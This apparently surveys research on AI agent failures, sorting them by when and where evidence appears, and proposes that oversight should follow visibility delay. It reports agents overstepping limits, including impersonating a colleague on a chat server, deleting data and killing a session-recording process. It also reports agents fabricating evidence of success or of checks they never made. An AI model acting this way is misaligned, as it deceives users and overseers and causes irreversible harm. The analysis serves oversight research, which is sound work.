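# Classifying AI Agent Failures by When and Where They Become Observable

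## What does it mean to sort agent failures by when and where they show?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps. It calls a tool, such as a command line, a web browser or a company's chat server, reads the result, and picks its next action. Agents write software, run scheduled jobs and handle correspondence. Researchers mostly sort their failures by kind, such as ignoring an instruction, going round in a loop, or stopping too early. One can also sort failures by visibility, meaning how long the first evidence takes to appear after the mistake and who is in a position to see it. An agent that mistypes a command usually gets an error message within the same step. An agent that puts a wrong rounding rule into a billing program may leave no visible sign until a customer adds up an invoice months later. Neither task is especially hard, but someone has to check for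 the second mistake to catch it early.

This observation leads to the proposal that people who supervise agents should choose where to look based on how long failures take to appear and how visible they are, rather than on task difficulty. Researchers often measure difficulty by the time a skilled person would need for the task. Testing the proposal requires some vocabulary, much of which predates language models.

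### Agents, runs, monitors and checkpoints

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software that assembles the model's input, carries out its tool calls, tracks state, and schedules checks and recovery. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls this software a harness. A step is one round of reasoning plus one action, and a run is one attempt at a task, from first step to last. Papers usually call the record of a run its trajectory. The trajectory alternates between what the agent did and what it got back, and it is often the only evidence available after a failure.

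Whether a run failed depends on what the task required. Wang and colleagues define a task by a goal that the final state must meet, conditions that must hold throughout, a set of authorised actions, and a budget. A run can reach the goal and still fail, for example if the agent took an unauthorised action along the way.

A monitor is a program that reads an agent's actions or results and flags or stops what looks wrong. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes monitors that track an agent's behaviour while it acts, flag anomalies, and either halt the run or refer the problem to a person.

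A checkpoint is a saved state to which work can return, but restoring it doesn't undo changes made outside that state. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company in which the agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's own saved state would have left the account renamed, because the chat server isn't part of that state. Restoring can also cause new damage, such as when the agent sends a payment a second time. Because the model writes the request afresh, the new one may differ enough from the old that the usual protection against duplicates doesn't catch it.

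### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes fail, error and fault, which everyday speech uses interchangeably. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of the error. In the billing example, the fault is the agent's misreading of the rounding rule, the error is the resulting wrong line in the program, and the failure occurs when a wrong invoice goes out. Many errors never cause a failure, because the system overwrites the bad state or never uses it.

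Avižienis and colleagues also define terms for visibility. An error is detected if a message or signal indicates its presence, and latent otherwise. A failure is signaled if the system's own checks warn the user, and unsignaled otherwise. The checks can also fail, either by raising a false alarm or by missing a real loss of service.

Some of these terms have since changed meaning. Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" for a system that stops delivering anything. Writers on agents now use it for a failure during which the usual checks show nothing wrong, which is close to the older "unsignaled failure". The newer sense is the one that matters for agents. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) also changes the meaning of "error", using it for a problematic step and reserving "failure" for the outcome of the run. Its "decisive error" is therefore closer to what the older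 vocabulary calls a fault.

### Gray failure

Quiet failures occurred in cloud services long before they occurred in AI agents. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) draws on incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In one type, a fault such as a driver bug left virtual machines with severe network trouble. The monitoring program still received heartbeats, short periodic messages meant to show that a machine is alive, because they travelled by a local route on the host computer that the bug did not affect. The program therefore recorded the machines as healthy and started no recovery until a customer complained.

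Huang and colleagues define gray failure as a case where at least one application that uses a system observes it to be unhealthy while the system's own observer finds it healthy. They call this mismatch differential observability. The two views can combine in four ways. If both the application and the observer detect a problem, repair starts soon. If only the observer detects it, repair can start before any application is affected. If only the application detects it, the failure is gray. If neither does, Huang and colleagues count no failure, or at most a latent one. A memory leak, where a program keeps failing to give back memory it no longer needs, typically starts with neither detecting a problem. It then disrupts the applications while the observer still reports health, and finally takes the whole system down, which both detect.

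With agents, many real failures fall into the case where neither the detector nor the user sees a problem, which Huang and colleagues could treat as mostly harmless. A cloud customer knows when the network has gone down, but a person who receives a fluent, well-organised and false summary may not know it is false. Wu (2026), who runs a personal-assistant agent and keeps detailed records of its silent incidents, calls this failing plausibly in *When Errors Become Narratives*. The language model turns an internal error into coherent text, and the user's view becomes as unreliable as the detector's.

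It is uncertain how many agent failures go unreported by users, but one study has estimated this for ordinary chat. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used a language model to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations with a failure, the user gave no overt sign of it. Newer models failed much less often on a sample of the same questions, but most of their failures were still invisible in this sense. Some users may have noticed a bad answer and left without complaining, so the 79% is not the share of failures that users missed. Abrupt departures are the most common pattern in the data. Chat also lacks the long chains of action that make agents different. Still, a monitor that relied on user complaints would miss most failures.

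### Four points in time

Gray failure describes the order of events but not their timing. Zhao and colleagues add timing for agents that work through a command line. They took failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a collection of tasks with automatic tests of the final result, and labeled up to three steps in each run. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two human annotators checked each failed run and decided the final labels.

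- **Onset**, $t_{err}$, is the moment of the mistake that leads to the failure. The annotators chose it in hindsight, with the whole run before them, and it need not be the first slip the agent made.
- **Lock-in**, $t_{lock}$, is the point after which the annotators saw no recovery. Zhao and colleagues are careful to add that this is an observation about the run as it went, and no proof that recovery was impossible.
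- **First sign**, $t_{obs}$, is the first evidence of the failure that some observer could have seen.

Evidence of a failure may be available and still go unread. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) warns that because agents run continuously and act between human checks, the decisions behind a problem may be long past when somebody notices it. In most of the failed runs they read, Wang and colleagues found evidence contradicting the mistake that no agent had acted on. This report therefore adds a fourth point to Zhao and colleagues' three. **Notice**, $t_{not}$, is the moment a person or program recognises the failure from such evidence.

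Each delay is the difference between two of the points. The last column applies them to a run that Zhao and colleagues describe, in which an agent built a website in the wrong directory.

| Quantity | Formula | Wrong-directory run |
|---|---|---|
| Fix window | $t_{lock} - t_{err}$ | 6 − 2 = 4 steps |
| Visibility delay | $t_{obs} - t_{err}$ | 23 − 2 = 21 steps |
| "Observability lag" of Zhao and colleagues | $t_{obs} - t_{lock}$ | 23 − 6 = 17 steps |
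| Notice delay | $t_{not} - t_{obs}$ | 0 steps, if the agent understood the message at step 23 |

The agent, GPT-5 in a harness called Terminus2, had to move into an existing code repository and build the site there. The onset came at step 2, when its command to change into the repository's directory failed without printing anything. A successful change of directory prints nothing either, so the agent assumed the command had worked. At step 6 it tried to set up a branch, again saw no output, and began the site in the wrong place. Zhao and colleagues put lock-in at this step because the agent never revisited its assumption. It wrote pages without an error from step 7 to step 22. At step 23 it tried to register the finished files with the version-control program git, which returned an error because the directory was not a repository.

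The "observability lag" starts at lock-in, and so leaves out the steps during which the agent could still have recovered. The visibility delay starts at the mistake. The two differ by exactly the fix window:

$$t_{obs} - t_{err} = (t_{lock} - t_{err}) + (t_{obs} - t_{lock})$$

In the wrong-directory run, that is 21 = 4 + 17. The lag can also be negative, because a sign sometimes appears while recovery is still possible. Comparing figures between papers requires checking which of the two each paper reports.

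The formulas also give a condition for a timely rescue. Notice falls inside the fix window only if

$$(t_{obs} - t_{err}) + (t_{not} - t_{obs}) \le t_{lock} - t_{err}$$

or in words, if visibility delay and notice delay together are no longer than the fix window. Here 21 steps of invisibility stood against a window of 4, so even a perfectly attentive reader of error messages would have come far too late. Supervisors have three ways to improve such a case. They can bring the sign forward, react to it faster, or keep the window open longer, for instance by saving checkpoints.

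Bringing the sign forward is possible because the first sign is no fixed property of the mistake. Had the agent printed its current directory at step 3, the output would have shown the wrong path, and the visibility delay would have been a single step. What an observer can see depends on which checks somebody runs and who gets the results. It is more exact, then, to give each place $p$ where evidence can appear a time of its own, $t_{obs}^{(p)}$, and to treat the first sign as the earliest of them:

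$$t_{obs} = \min_p \; t_{obs}^{(p)}$$

Gray failure is the special case in which the user's time comes before the detector's.

### The classification

Agent failures can be sorted by when evidence of the failure appears and where it appears. The evidence can appear in the same step as the mistake, later in the run, after the agent hands over its work, weeks or months into use, or only if someone searches for it. Failures whose first sign or harm comes after the run or the hand-over are called delayed-consequence failures.

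The places where a failure can show are the positions from which an observer could see it. The agent's own output includes the log of the run and the work it delivers. A test is any automatic check. A reviewer is a person who inspects the work before accepting it, which is a less reliable check than it sounds. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw an agent's coding work. They tested the code and read its results, but in about half of the cases with a silent defect, none of their checks brought it to light. They were about as confident on tasks where they caught defects as on tasks where they did not.

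Users see something different, and often late. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists cases in which users regain control only after the consequential actions have begun or finished. How noticeable a failure seems to users also varies with experience. In the study reported in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), participants who had never experienced a failure rated it as less noticeable than those who had. Finally, a third party's system is anything outside the agent operator's control, such as a bank, a mail provider or a supplier's order book.

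Whether anyone can undo the harm needs a separate label. Partnership on AI counts payments, deleted data and sent messages as irreversible, work in a sandbox or test environment as reversible, and actions through other companies' services as reversible under conditions. A failure can be locked in and still be reversible. The agent that put the website in the wrong directory could no longer fix the mistake in that run, but a person could have moved the files in a minute. A failure can also be fully visible and impossible to repair. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cautions that rollback, a standard tool of oversight, may be impossible once an agent has taken an irreversible action.

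*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that the public hears mainly of dramatic incidents, such as Replit's coding agent deleting a live production database, while companies find subtler failures internally and seldom publish them. The table therefore mixes documented cases, which have a source, with invented ones, which are in italics. Each cell shows when evidence first appears in that place, so one failure can occupy several columns, on different rows. "Partly" means that someone can correct the fault, but other people have already acted on it or suffered a loss.

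| Evidence appears | In the agent's own output | In a test | On a reviewer's screen | In the user's view | In a third party's system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In the same step** | Wu: a job logs that it has stopped filtering; nobody reads the line. Undo: yes | *A syntax check rejects the file the agent has just saved.* Undo: yes | *An approver spots the wrong payee before the payment leaves.* Undo: yes | *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*: an owner watches her agent delete all her emails. Undo: no | Wang and colleagues: the agent renames its account on the company's chat server. Undo: yes, but only on that server |
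| **Later in the run** | Zhao and colleagues: git refuses files built in the wrong directory. Undo: yes | Zhao and colleagues: a check at step 14 exposes a mistake from step 4. Undo: yes | *A supervisor looks in and finds the agent repeating a failed command.* Undo: yes | *The agent asks for a seat preference on a flight for the wrong day.* Undo: partly | *A mail provider blocks the account after hundreds of mistaken messages.* Undo: no |
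| **After hand-over** | *The delivered script crashes on its first real input.* Undo: yes | *The nightly tests fail on code accepted that afternoon.* Undo: yes | *A second reviewer finds a change to a file outside the task.* Undo: yes | Wu: an evening digest announces a software release that never happened. Undo: partly | *A supplier delivers the wrong part, exactly as ordered.* Undo: partly |
| **Weeks or months into use** | *A scheduled agent's summaries grow thin as its memory file fills up.* Undo: yes | Wu: a trial of a new check reveals 67 old ones that had tested nothing for months. Undo: partly | *A new maintainer finds two conflicting copies of one rule.* Undo: yes | *A customer adds up an invoice and finds the rounding wrong.* Undo: partly | *A tax office rejects a return the agent filed in spring.* Undo: partly |
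| **Never without a search** | Wang and colleagues: an agent claims a check it never made; only comparison with the log shows it. Undo: yes | Wu: the tests share the code's wrong assumption and keep passing. Undo: yes | *Looks Fine to Me*: reviewers run tests and read outputs, and the defect stays hidden. Undo: yes | Potts and Sudhof: a user accepts a confident wrong answer. Undo: partly | *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*: a coding assistant reproduces open-source code without attribution. Undo: partly |

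The job that stopped filtering and the tests that shared a wrong assumption come from the same incident in Wu's records. A component looked for a file in three locations, all of them wrong for the live system, and fell back to an unfiltered mode. The tests could not have caught this because their author had laid out the test files according to the same mistaken idea. The log recorded the fallback immediately, so the visibility delay was zero by the strict definition, but the fallback lasted five days. Almost all of the delay was notice delay. Reading the log would have shortened it, but adding more tests of the same sort would not have.

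When the emails were deleted, the right person could see the evidence immediately, but the harm still happened because there was almost no fix window. For actions like this, a useful check has to run before the action does.

### Why a symptom label does not say where a check belongs

Existing classifications of agent failures also sort them by where they occur, but usually by location inside the agent. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) divides failures by whether they appear in the agent's reasoning, control flow or actions. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, examined 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects and sorted them into 34 types by component, with separate lists of symptoms and root causes. Developers need this kind of classification to repair a bug, but it does not show a supervisor when the bug would have become visible, or to whom.

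Wang and colleagues tested how much a symptom reveals about a failure's origin. They had a language model, Claude, read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems in full and find the earliest mistake in each whose consequences led to the failure. Claude classified each mistake by the phase of work in which it occurred (task setting, planning, execution, reading results, verification or hand-over) and by the kind of state it first corrupted, such as the agent's beliefs about the task, its connection to a tool, or the messages between agents. The same runs also received symptom labels from MAST, a widely used list of failure modes for multi-agent systems that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025.

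Each of the ten common labels covered between 4 and 11 distinct points of origin. "Incorrect verification" is the clearest case. It applied to 44 runs, and in all of them a check had approved something it should have stopped. These failures originated in 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabricated facts or results, 6 garbled hand-offs between agents, 4 misread observations and 2 defective task descriptions. A check against fabrication has to trace where a claimed fact came from, while a check against a garbled hand-off has to compare the task in progress with the one the user set. Someone who knows only that "verification failed" cannot tell which check to build or at what stage to run it. Different labels also shared origins, with bad planning based on the agent's beliefs about the task among the three most frequent origins for all ten.

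The range of 4 to 11 origins per label makes labels look somewhat less informative than they are. For incorrect verification, the three most common of the eight origins account for 31 of the 44 runs, so the label does narrow the search. The number of origins also rises with the number of runs, and the labels with only 4 origins had five and seven runs. A single language model located the origins, and no second human reader checked them, although the model's choice was within one step of an independent human label in 59% of the runs where Wang and colleagues could compare the two. The finding that one symptom has several origins in different phases would probably hold in a recount, though the exact figures might change.

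A supervisor can tell from a failure's row and column which observer could have caught it and how soon, but not why the agent went wrong. Choosing a repair still requires a diagnosis, because the wrong-directory run and a run with a missing password could sit in the same cell and need entirely different repairs.

### Who argues for which part of the proposal

The proposal is that oversight should depend on how long failures take to appear and how visible they are, not on how difficult the task is. Several groups argue for parts of this, mostly without referring to one another, but no single document appears to contain all of it.

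Zhao and colleagues conclude from their runs that developers should validate and intervene during the run rather than rely on judging the final result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes a similar argument about human supervision, that assessment has to happen during execution because reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch an agent's errors. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) treats real-time monitoring as one of three oversight practices, alongside steering the agent and auditing its work afterwards. These practices fall at different points on the table's time axis.

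Partnership on AI's framework recommends that the strength of failure detection depend on the stakes of an agent's actions, whether they can be reversed, and what the agent's design allows it to do, such as choosing its own tools or keeping a memory between sessions. It recommends checks before actions, during them and across steps, since no single control catches everything. The framework accounts for whether an action can be undone, but covers the delay before a failure becomes visible only briefly.

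Two papers argue for visibility. Huang and colleagues advise cloud operators to close the gap between what the detector observes and what the application observes. *Looks Fine to Me* concludes that people need help recognising when the evidence they have cannot support the judgement they are about to make.

The evidence is thinnest on whether delay or task difficulty is the better guide to where supervision should go, and none of these works compares the two directly. Wu comes closest, finding that how long an incident went unnoticed was associated with its distance from any existing observer, not with the complexity of the code. Wu also calls for incident reports to record how long a failure went unnoticed and who eventually noticed it. But code complexity is related to task difficulty, not the same as it, and the finding rests on 22 incidents in one person's system, which that person and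 an AI collaborator classified themselves.

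## How soon does a mistake show within a single run?

Most of the timing data come from agents that work at a command line, because these agents leave a complete log. In the runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated, which include the wrong-directory example, the fatal mistake usually came early and the first evidence of it appeared roughly ten steps later. The timing differs for other kinds of work. In many failed runs, the evidence was in the log well before the end but the agent didn't use it, so part of the delay comes from agents not noticing evidence they already have.

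### Onset, lock-in and first sign at the command line

Zhao and colleagues used 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, each attempted by seven models in three harnesses. Of the 1,794 usable runs, 1,184 failed. The two annotators of each run agreed closely on the three time points, with a weighted kappa of at least 0.94 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is agreement expected by chance). However, both annotators saw the same model-drafted labels, which may have raised their agreement.

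The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The median onset was step 7, the median lock-in about step 12, and the median first sign about step 16.

Subtracting the first two medians suggests a fix window of five steps, but the median fix window was one step. Both figures are correct, because the median of a set of differences need not equal the difference between two medians. Three invented runs reproduce the pattern:

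| Invented run | Onset | Lock-in | Fix window |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 12 | 9 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| C | 14 | 15 | 1 |
| **Median** | **7** | **12** | **1** |

The median onset comes from run B and the median lock-in from run A, so the difference between them doesn't describe any single run. In the real data, 39.1% of the decisive mistakes left no step between onset and lock-in, so only a check before the action or in the same step could have helped. Another 43.9% left three or more steps, and 239 runs stayed recoverable for over ten steps, which was plenty of time to step in.

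The ten steps between onset and first sign are only an order-of-magnitude estimate. They too are the difference between two medians, and these medians cover different runs. Every failed run has an onset, but a run that never showed a sign is left out of the second median, even though its visibility delay was the longest. Zhao and colleagues report that 72% of failed runs received an observable error signal, so the runs without one may be more than a quarter of the total. Leaving them out makes the typical delay look shorter than it was, and subtracting medians can err in either direction.

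### Timing in other kinds of work

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 runs in software repair, terminal work and bioinformatics. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, meaning the earliest step that was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time. In the failed terminal runs released as a benchmark, the median first mistake was at step 7, and the median run length was 24 steps.

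Rahman and colleagues' study shares much of its data with Zhao and colleagues', so its similar finding is not a fully independent replication. Both studies used a large collection of annotated coding-agent runs published in *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026). That collection supplied 71.4% of the runs in Zhao and colleagues' dataset, and Rahman and colleagues drew their terminal and software runs from it and one other collection.

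Mistakes came later in software repair, where the median first mistake was at step 14 and the median run was 23 steps long. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also found that the critical error often fell in the middle or late part of a run. Its 486 failed runs came from simulated customer service and large software tasks, where an agent spends its early steps asking questions or reading code, before it has to make a choice that could be the critical error.

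In one run, a customer with a $200 budget wanted to change an airline booking. At step 25 of 49, the agent offered to upgrade only the outbound flight to business class, although its instructions required all flights in a booking to share a cabin class. When it submitted the change at step 27, the system priced both flights as business class, and the $725 charge exceeded the customer's gift card balance. This was the first sign of the mistake, two steps after the agent made it. The agent treated this as a payment problem, tried other ways to pay, and finally passed the customer to a human.

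Delays were longer in desktop applications. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 619 failed runs on tasks that averaged more than 60 steps and often crossed several programs. Over four-fifths of the root causes were mistakes in reading the screen, planning, or deciding when to stop. These mistakes produce no error message and leave the screen looking plausible. They took a median of 17 steps to become visible, and 60% did so only at the final step. In one run, an agent auditing subscriptions skipped seven real payment profiles at step 14 and invented the charges. Fifty steps later, the invented figures were in a saved memo and a draft post.

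Hu and colleagues define this latency as the time until the model detects the error, so the 17 steps probably include both visibility delay and notice delay. They aren't directly comparable with the ten steps at the command line.

### Does every failed run have one decisive mistake?

Timing a failure's onset assumes that the failure began at a particular step. Rahman and colleagues' annotators found no single decisive mistake in 588 runs, about 43% of those that failed. The paper describes these failures as building up gradually through several weak decisions. Zhao and colleagues, working from partly the same collection, assigned a decisive error to every failed run. Whether a run has an onset therefore seems to depend on the annotation rules as well as on the run.

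Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, replaced judgement with experiment. They rebuilt the state of a failed run after a given step, restarted the agent from there many times, and counted how often it succeeded. If $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$, this estimates

$$V(h_t) = \Pr[\text{success} \mid h_t, \text{ remaining steps}]$$

The decisive step is where $V$ drops the most, as measured by $V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)$. The point of no return is where $V$ falls close to zero and stays there, which makes it a measured counterpart to lock-in. Each curve took 331 restarts on average.

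Shen and colleagues asked four language models to mark the first mistake in each of 47 failed software runs, using Rahman and colleagues' rubric. They then measured $V$, the agent's chance of success, before and after 95 marked steps. It did not drop at 64 of them. A human annotator did somewhat better on a much smaller sample, with no drop at 5 of 10 steps.

The marked steps may still have been mistakes. $V$ compares a step with what the same agent usually does. If the agent nearly always adopts a certain wrong assumption, its chances are already low beforehand, so adopting it changes them little. $V$ also stays the same when the agent makes a mistake it usually repairs. The experiment does show that a label made in hindsight is weak evidence about when a rescue had to happen. However, it covered small open-weight agents on software tasks, and most of the labels came from models, while Zhao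 and colleagues had people make the final decision. Their medians are still good evidence that terminal runs go wrong early, but "step 7" is more precise than the method can support.

### Why the mistakes are quiet

Zhao and colleagues attributed 57.9% of decisive errors to the agent ignoring, forgetting or misreading available information. Another 32.8% came from a lack of knowledge or ability, and 9.4% from obstacles in the environment. Misused information was the largest category in all 21 combinations of model and harness, with shares from 44% to 80%.

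A false premise was the most common single cause, at 30.7%. One agent had to create a shared directory under `/srv` and tried to use sudo, which runs commands with administrator rights, but sudo was not installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission, built the directory somewhere else, and set up the access rules there. In its final check, it confirmed that the rules were in place on the misplaced directory. Commands that follow from a false premise are often valid, so the system does not reject them.

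Later steps then build on the mistake. Rahman and colleagues found that after a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software runs and 5.3% in terminal runs. After a wrong step, those rates rose to 40.4% and 58.1%. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) found a similar decline on synthetic tasks with exact answers. The first error tended to come about a third of the way into a run, and accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last. When the task was to follow a hidden chain one link at a time, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with four links but 13% of the time with sixteen.

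Mittal's projections to real benchmarks are less usable. They assume a mean reliability of 0.61 per step and a success rate of $0.61^H$ over $H$ steps. For eight steps, that formula gives about 2%, but the paper reports 42%.

Many mistakes do no lasting harm. In 71% of Zhao and colleagues' successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. Qi and colleagues tracked individual errors in 50 failed runs from two older collections. They found 381 errors, including one critical error per run, and classified what happened to the other 331. Of those 331, agents later repaired 205 (61.9%, or 54% of all 381 errors), 104 persisted to the end (31.4%), and 22 remained but affected nothing (6.6%). The split is approximate because annotators agreed only modestly on what became of each error (kappa of 0.378). An alarm triggered by every error would still mostly flag errors that the agent would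 later fix.

### Failed runs that end without a sign

Rahman and colleagues call a failure silent when the run's last step looks correct on its own. They found that 84.1% of failed software and terminal runs were silent, though a figure caption in the same paper gives 83.5%. The share was 70.7% for software and 87.6% for terminal work.

Part of this follows from the definitions, since every step in a failed run with no identifiable mistake counts as correct, including the last. Such runs make up half of the software failures and 43% of the terminal failures. Among the remaining failures, the published shares, taken at face value, imply that the last step looked correct in roughly 40% of software runs and nearly 80% of terminal runs. The terminal figure is still striking, but the software figure is much less so.

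In 26% of Zhao and colleagues' failed runs, the agent ended by claiming success based on made-up evidence. The fabrication began at lock-in or later in 84% of these cases, which suggests that it is usually a response to being stuck rather than the original cause. Someone who reads only the closing message of such a run sees the least reliable part of the log.

The harness can also produce a misleading ending. Wang and colleagues searched the raw logs of 58 runs of one multi-agent system and found that the model provider's content filter had cut off the coordinating agent in 26 of them. In 25 of those 26, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

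A passing result can also hide harm. Rahman and colleagues had language models audit all the runs for unsafe actions, including those the benchmark had scored as solved. The main judge flagged 65 actions. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% the agent acknowledged no risk. Most were overwritten files, deleted data or destroyed databases. One agent deleted the installed packages of its own environment. Another killed the process recording its session, and the benchmark scored the task as solved.

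Of 2,518 runs, between 3 and 14 were solved but contained an irreversible, destructive action, depending on the judge. The count is small, and uncertain because the judges disagreed. But 54% of the flagged actions were on steps that the annotators had marked correct, because the labels measured progress on the task. A test of the final result would miss these actions for the same reason.

### Evidence that no agent used

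Wang and colleagues checked 95 failed runs for anything before the end that contradicted the mistake. They found such evidence in 68 runs (72%), but in 60 of those (88%) no agent acted on it. In 41 of those 60 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent that was supposed to verify a list of gyms remarked that the distances were "simulated" and reported the gyms as verified anyway.

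In 32 of the 68 runs, the contrary evidence was already present when the agent made the mistake, so the visibility delay was zero and all of the delay was notice delay. In most of the 68 runs, the notice delay lasted until the run ended.

Claude also did this annotation, again without a human check, and knowing how a run ended makes it easier to see an earlier message as contradicting a belief. Still, even if many of the 60 unused warnings found in 95 runs were mislabeled, such warnings would be common.

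Li and colleagues describe the same pattern in coding agents, which often retrieved the relevant information but did not use it to make the right change.

Zhao and colleagues' figures support the same conclusion. Error signals were about as common in successful runs (74%) as in failed ones (72%). Before lock-in, agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. The comparison is partly circular, because an agent that recovers has usually responded to something, but it rules out a simple shortage of signals as the main difference between successful and failed runs.

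Even after noticing a problem, an agent often fails to fix it. In Wang and colleagues' sample, an agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and no response fully removed the faulty belief or state. Typically the agent made a new plan based on the same false belief. Zhao and colleagues found that in 24% of failed runs, the agent detected a problem but kept repairing the wrong thing, for a median of 21 further steps. The airline agent in the gift card example did much the same.

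Rahman and colleagues' comparison of software and terminal work suggests that recovery depends more on the type of work than on whether the agent notices its mistake. (They call the terminal runs "computer use", although the agents typed commands and did not operate desktop applications.) Software agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved 72% of the tasks in which they made one. Terminal agents usually noticed their first mistake but solved only 19% of such tasks. Within each group, noticing made almost no difference to recovery. Software agents recovered 76% of the time whether or not they had noticed, and terminal agents recovered 18% of the time if they had noticed and 16% if they had not.

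Rahman and colleagues attribute the contrast to the tests that come with software projects, which expose errors and confirm repairs even when the agent's own reasoning has missed the problem. This is plausible, but nobody removed the tests to see whether recovery fell, and the terminal tasks may simply have been harder to rescue. Rahman and colleagues call the contrast directional because it rests on smaller samples than their main results.

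An agent can also lose the evidence of its own mistake. Hu and colleagues let agents see only their 20 most recent screenshots, as many deployed systems do to save cost, and restarted each agent at various numbers of steps after its own mistake. At 25 steps, when the screenshot of the mistake was gone, no model recovered without help. Telling an agent where the mistake was improved recovery by up to nearly three times as much as telling it only that there was one. Consistent with this, Mittal found that agents' performance declined faster when they could see less of their history.

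### Which models the figures describe

| Study | Failed runs behind the main figures | Models acting as agents | Who made the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 1,184 | Seven, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | People, from a model's draft |
| Rahman and colleagues | About 1,370 | Mostly GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and three open-weight models; newer ones in 102 science runs | People for the mistakes, models for their type and for noticing |
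| Wang and colleagues | 95 | Multi-agent systems from two public collections | A model |
| Qi and colleagues | 486 | GPT-5 and others in customer service; GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and others in software | People, with models' suggestions |
| Hu and colleagues | 619 | GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi-K3 and three smaller open-weight models | People |

The best timing data therefore describe models from 2025. Most of Mittal's nine models are even older or smaller, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

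Hu and colleagues provide the best evidence on newer agents. GPT 5.5 completed 85.0% of their tasks from a clean start, compared with 5.1% for OpenCUA-72B, the weakest model. When the two resumed their own failed runs without a hint, GPT 5.5 recognised that something was wrong in 37.7% of cases and OpenCUA-72B in 20.2%. GPT 5.5 still missed most of its failures, but there were only 27 of them, and they were probably harder to spot. GPT-6 models appear in these studies only as judges of other agents' runs, in the experiment by Shen and colleagues, so there are no measurements here of the onset or visibility delay of their own failures.

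## How long do faults in agent-written code stay hidden after merging?

Coding agents usually submit their work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge into the main code or reject. After a merge, the first sign of a fault appears outside the agent's log, perhaps in a failed build, a bug report or a customer's complaint. Public repositories record every later change, so researchers can follow merged code over time. Their follow-ups run from 30 days to about a year, which is short compared with how long bugs can last in older software. In the Linux kernel, half of the known bugs lasted more than eight months.

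### What each stage can expose

Automatic tests expose crashes, as well as wrong results on the inputs someone thought to include. A reviewer can also spot a misread request or a change to the wrong file, though reviewers often miss defects. Merging exposes clashes with everyone else's work. Release exposes the code to real customers, heavy load and attackers. The rounding error in the billing program could pass every stage before release if no test included an amount ending in half a cent.

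Many changes skip human review. Duma and colleagues, cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026), found no record of it for 61.4% of agent pull requests. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) compared projects by their share of unreviewed merges. Where that share was ten percentage points higher, later commits (saved changes to a repository) changed agent lines about 6% faster relative to human lines. This is weak evidence for review, because the measure includes every later edit, and the six project characteristics in the model together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

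Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, studied what tests let through. They gave 150 Python security tasks to seven agent frameworks, all running the small and now old model GPT-4o-mini, and obtained 1,030 usable runs. They checked each patch at four levels:

- **Syntax:** the code parses.
- **Function:** the code loads and passes the available tests.
- **Static analysis:** Bandit, a tool that scans Python code without running it, reports no severe weakness.
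- **Exploitability:** a scoring rule looks for risky combinations, such as outside input alongside a dangerous operation.

The researchers then read the patches that passed the first two levels and failed either of the others. They confirmed 170 silent failures, or 16.5% of the runs. In one, the agent had to repair code that built a shell command from a user's input. It added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the unsafe command. The tests passed because they contained only harmless inputs.

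The agent had left out a necessary protection in 48.2% of the confirmed cases, introduced a new weakness in 30.6%, and written an inadequate defence in 21.2%. Some frameworks included a reviewing agent, which had not stopped any of these flaws. This is little evidence of how many flaws such reviewers stop, because only patches that passed review could be counted. The 16.5% figure may be too low for these agents, since nobody read the unflagged patches, and it may not hold for newer models.

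### Tool warnings, later edits and repairs

Most studies of merged agent code use AIDev, a public collection of more than 900,000 agent pull requests from before August 2025, with a much smaller sample of human ones, so their results overlap and describe the agents of that period. The studies also measure different things, which are easy to confuse.

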